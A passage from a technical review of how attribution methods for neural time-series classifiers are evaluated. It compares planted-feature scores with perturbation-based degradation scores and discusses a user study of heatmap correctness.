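The team trained a ResNet and an InceptionTime network on 1,000 series per dataset and explained the networks' predictions for 300 others with gradients, Integrated Gradients and feature occlusion. Both networks were at least 90% accurate on every dataset, except that InceptionTime was 72% accurate on pulses of different heights.

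To measure how well an attribution finds the planted feature, they lowered a threshold through its scores, computed precision and recall at each step by counting readings, and took the area under the resulting curve (AUC-PR). A random ranking gets an area equal to the prevalence, the share of the series that the feature covers. They corrected for this with

$$\text{AUC-PR}' = \frac{\text{AUC-PR} - \text{prevalence}}{1 - \text{prevalence}},$$

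which is about 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. An AUC-PR of 0.6 becomes 0.5 for a feature of 30 steps and 0.33 for one of 60.

They compared this with the degradation score, which they computed by replacing readings one at a time with zeros or noise. They stopped once they had replaced as many readings as the planted feature contained.

The two measures often disagreed. Attributions were better for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets when judged by known location, but better for class 0 in six of the eight when judged by degradation score. The rank correlation between the measures, computed separately for each dataset and class, ranged from −0.18 to 0.291. Baer and colleagues conclude that perturbation analysis does not reliably show whether an attribution has found the feature that separates the classes.

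The correlations probably understate the agreement a little, because the team computed them for each series before averaging, and three attribution methods and two networks give only a few scores per series. The reversal between the classes is more striking, but it comes mostly from one of the two networks.

### The reversal is mostly a ResNet result

The next table shows the published scores averaged over the attribution methods and, for the degradation score, also over both kinds of replacement. Each cell gives the average for class 0, then class 1. The table leaves out the two level-shift datasets, where scores were low on both measures.

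| Dataset | ResNet, AUC-PR′ | ResNet, degradation score | InceptionTime, AUC-PR′ | InceptionTime, degradation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse, different heights | 0.19 / 0.29 | 0.54 / −0.08 | 0.42 / 0.64 | 0.27 / 0.02 |
| Sine, different heights | 0.23 / 0.43 | 0.50 / 0.07 | 0.20 / 0.63 | 0.37 / 0.43 |
| Trend, different heights | 0.09 / 0.15 | 0.43 / −0.04 | 0.34 / 0.49 | 0.14 / 0.41 |
| Pulse, different lengths | 0.19 / 0.28 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.25 / 0.67 | 0.12 / 0.42 |
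| Sine, different lengths | 0.24 / 0.33 | 0.56 / −0.01 | 0.35 / 0.50 | 0.26 / 0.34 |
| Trend, different lengths | −0.01 / 0.03 | 0.17 / −0.08 | 0.22 / 0.29 | 0.16 / 0.14 |

The two measures favour opposite classes in all six datasets with ResNet, but the same class in four of the six with InceptionTime. One of the two exceptions is the dataset on which InceptionTime was only 72% accurate, and in the other the degradation scores differ by just 0.02.

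So planted features and perturbation can agree, even on this data. Any explanation of the reversal has to account for the difference between the networks, which the most obvious explanations fail to do.

One explanation is that some features contain more evidence than the network needs. Suppose the network needs any 20 readings of a feature to recognise it, and its score drops from 1 to 0 when fewer remain. A perfect attribution removes the feature's readings first. If the feature has 30 readings, the network's score drops after 10 replacements and stays at 0 for the remaining 20, so the degradation score is 20/30, or 0.67 (assuming the LeRF curve stays at 1). If the feature has 60 readings, the network's score drops only after 40 replacements, and the degradation score is 20/60, or 0.33. The attribution is perfect both times, but the degradation score for class 0 is twice as high. A taller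 feature could also lower the degradation score, since each remaining reading is stronger evidence.

The stopping rule creates a second disadvantage for class 1 when the lengths differ. With a perfect attribution, the LeRF test replaces 30 of the 120 background readings for class 0, but 60 of the 90 for class 1. Replacing two thirds of the background is more likely to disturb the network than replacing a quarter, which lowers the LeRF curve and the degradation score. But this can't be the whole explanation, because ResNet shows the same reversal when both features last 60 steps.

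An opposite effect should make the degradation score higher for class 1, as it was for InceptionTime in four of the six datasets. If the test removes part of a long or tall class 1 feature, the rest looks like the short or low feature of class 0. Removing part of a class 0 feature only makes it shorter or weaker, so a network may become more confident in class 0.

Perhaps both effects are present, and which is stronger depends on the network. But ResNet's scores for class 1 are close to zero and sometimes negative, so the learned bias suspected on real data also seems possible here, with replacement values that resemble class 1.

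### When a correct attribution misses the planted feature

The known locations are also an imperfect reference, because a planted feature shows where the evidence is in the data but not how much of it the network used.

Šimić and colleagues object to the precision and recall scores of the 2020 benchmark. They argue that a well-trained network may need only a fraction of the planted readings, so an attribution that marks only that fraction shouldn't lose points for omitting the rest.

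In the 2020 datasets with plain Gaussian noise, each reading in the block is shifted up or down by 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The average of only three such readings therefore identifies the class 96% of the time. In the easiest layouts, the block has more than 875 readings, so a network could meet the team's 95% accuracy requirement while ignoring nearly all of them.

The objection is weaker against the recall formula that Ismail and colleagues used. It divides by the relevance that the attribution itself assigns inside the block, so a planted reading with a score of zero doesn't count as missed. But this makes recall nearly useless, and less informative than precision, because a random attribution gets about the same recall as a perfect one. The readings that hold the top 10% of a random attribution's relevance also hold about 10% of its relevance inside the block,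 and a perfect attribution's recall is also 10%.

The objection applies fully to AUC-PR′, which counts readings. Suppose a network uses 15 of the feature's readings, and a correct attribution ranks those 15 first and all other readings at random. Its AUC-PR′ is about 0.59 if the feature has 30 readings and 0.38 if it has 60, so partial use can create a large gap between classes. But when the lengths differ, partial use would make class 1 score lower, and class 1 usually scored higher, so something else must have caused its lead.

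The level shifts are a real example of the problem. Both networks were 100% accurate when the shifts differed in length, yet feature occlusion on InceptionTime had an AUC-PR′ of −0.183 for class 1, worse than random. Baer and colleagues suspect that attributions concentrate on the points where the level changes rather than on the whole shifted stretch. They acknowledge that networks may legitimately rely on these points, in which case the standard measures rate the attributions too low.

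Class 0 is also at a disadvantage because its feature is a weaker or shorter version of the one in class 1, and this may explain most of the gap. A network may detect only the strong feature and predict class 0 when it is absent. The planted readings in a class 0 series would then be irrelevant to the prediction, or even evidence against it. A correct attribution with signed scores would rank them last and get a poor AUC-PR′.

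*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports an example of the same problem from research on graph networks. The network in the example predicts the first class by default and the second only when it finds the second class's planted pattern. No attribution method can recover the first class's pattern, because the network never uses it.

The artificial data may also contain unintended clues. Baer and colleagues standardised their series before training. If they standardised each series separately, a tall feature would shrink the background noise more than a low one, because it adds more to the total variance. For the sine waves of different heights, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 0.75 in class 1 and 0.91 in class 0. A network could use this difference to help tell the classes apart, and a correct attribution would then mark background readings. It is unknown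 whether these networks did so.

Baer warns about this kind of shortcut in a later description of software for making such datasets. The usual assumption is that an accurate network must rely on the planted feature because nothing else separates the classes, but this assumption fails if the classes also differ in their general statistics. He still defends planted features as a sanity check that complements perturbation tests, which seems right. If ten attribution methods all miss the feature on an accurate network, the result needs explaining, though the cause may be the network rather than the methods.

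The planted task also has to be hard enough to be worth explaining. Serramazza and colleagues (2023) found that a simple linear classifier was perfectly accurate on three commonly used artificial datasets, and they recommended against using them to study time series methods. InterpretTime's artificial data, where the class depends on the sum of two frequencies, are harder to classify.

### Taking the answer from the network

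A fairer standard would come from the network itself. One option is to explain a model whose reasoning is visible, such as a linear model. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) favours this approach because any error must then come from the attribution. However, attribution methods are meant for more complex models, and a method that does well on linear models could do badly on a ResNet.

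Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, keep a complex classifier and measure what it uses. They trace the outline of each artificial bird in the FunnyBirds dataset. The distances from successive points on the outline to the bird's centre form a time series of up to 1,251 readings. To measure how much a wing matters, they delete the wing from the picture, trace the new outline and record the fall in the class score.

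RISE matched these measured importances best, with a similarity of 0.522, where 1 is a perfect match. LIME reached 0.442 and KernelSHAP 0.007. KernelSHAP again had to score every reading separately, which had already worsened its results in several perturbation studies.

This answers the objection that the network may not use the planted feature, but the "known answer" is now itself the result of a perturbation test. The test is unusually good because a bird without a wing still produces a sensible outline. But it removes one part at a time, so if either the beak or the tail alone is enough to identify a bird, both get an importance of zero. The test also resembles the way RISE computes its scores. Deleting a wing can also shorten the outline, which shifts all the later readings, so part of the fall may have nothing to do with the wing.

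Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, reject comparison with an ideal explanation and sensitivity to the removal of important inputs as standards for evaluating explanations, and propose a third. In a follow-up, *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026), they point out that different models can make identical predictions for different reasons. One network might recognise a sine wave and another the quieter background around it. Scoring both networks' attributions against the same planted answer would compare at least one network's attributions with features that network does not use.

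More data may not settle the dispute, because it is partly about definitions. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that "accurately representing model behaviour" leaves several choices open, and that different tests make those choices differently. A low correlation between two measures in the 2025 experiment therefore doesn't by itself show that perturbation is the faulty measure.

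### Do more correct explanations help people?

Both kinds of score are supposed to identify attributions that help people understand a model, but there is little evidence that they do. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) had participants study a classifier's predictions on images together with heatmaps, then predict its output for new images. It found no clear relation between correctness scores and participants' performance. But heatmaps from different methods also look different, and people can often recognise what is in a photograph without a heatmap.

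In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed both complications. They showed 200 online participants curves of 200 readings and asked which of two classes an AI would choose. Each curve was a random walk with a small peak (class A) or valley (class B) added over 30 readings. The random walk had its own peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed the heatmap to know where to look. The team used no real AI, so they could set the correctness of the heatmaps exactly.

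Each participant saw heatmaps at one of four levels of correctness. At the highest level, the highlighted region completely covered the added peak or valley. For the other three, the team shifted the region sideways until the overlap was 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then made 20 predictions without it, for which random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

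| Overlap with the true feature | Participants | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Described the correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% overlap than with perfect heatmaps (100% overlap). The estimated loss from 100% to 85% was 6.6 percentage points, but this comparison was inconclusive because the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Baer and colleagues found no significant loss between 70% and 55%, and they ruled out a loss of 10 points or more.

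They interpret this as a threshold above 70%, below which further errors hardly matter. A simpler explanation is that accuracy was already close to chance. The 70% group was only 4.4 points above guessing, so a loss of 10 points would have meant doing worse than chance. Accuracy fell by 6.6 and 8.1 points in the earlier steps, which fits a steady decline that stops at chance equally well.

The averages also combine two very different groups of participants. With perfect heatmaps, 23 of the 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, while many of the others stayed near chance. At 70% and 55% overlap, nobody got more than 15 right. Less correct heatmaps therefore seem to reduce the number of people who work out the rule, rather than make everyone slightly less accurate.

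Only 12 of the 23 successful participants described the correct rule, while nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Some may have struggled to put an abstract shape into words. Participants' own sense of understanding was also unreliable. In the 55% group, whose predictions were close to guesses, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those who saw perfect heatmaps.

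Every group saw a heatmap, so the study can't show whether a poor one is worse than none. It measures correctness as overlap with a known location, which had little correlation with the degradation score in the 2025 experiment. The results therefore don't show that raising a degradation score from 0.4 to 0.5 would help anyone. All the heatmaps highlighted a region of about the same size, so the study also couldn't test whether people understand more compact explanations better, which is the usual reason for rewarding compactness.
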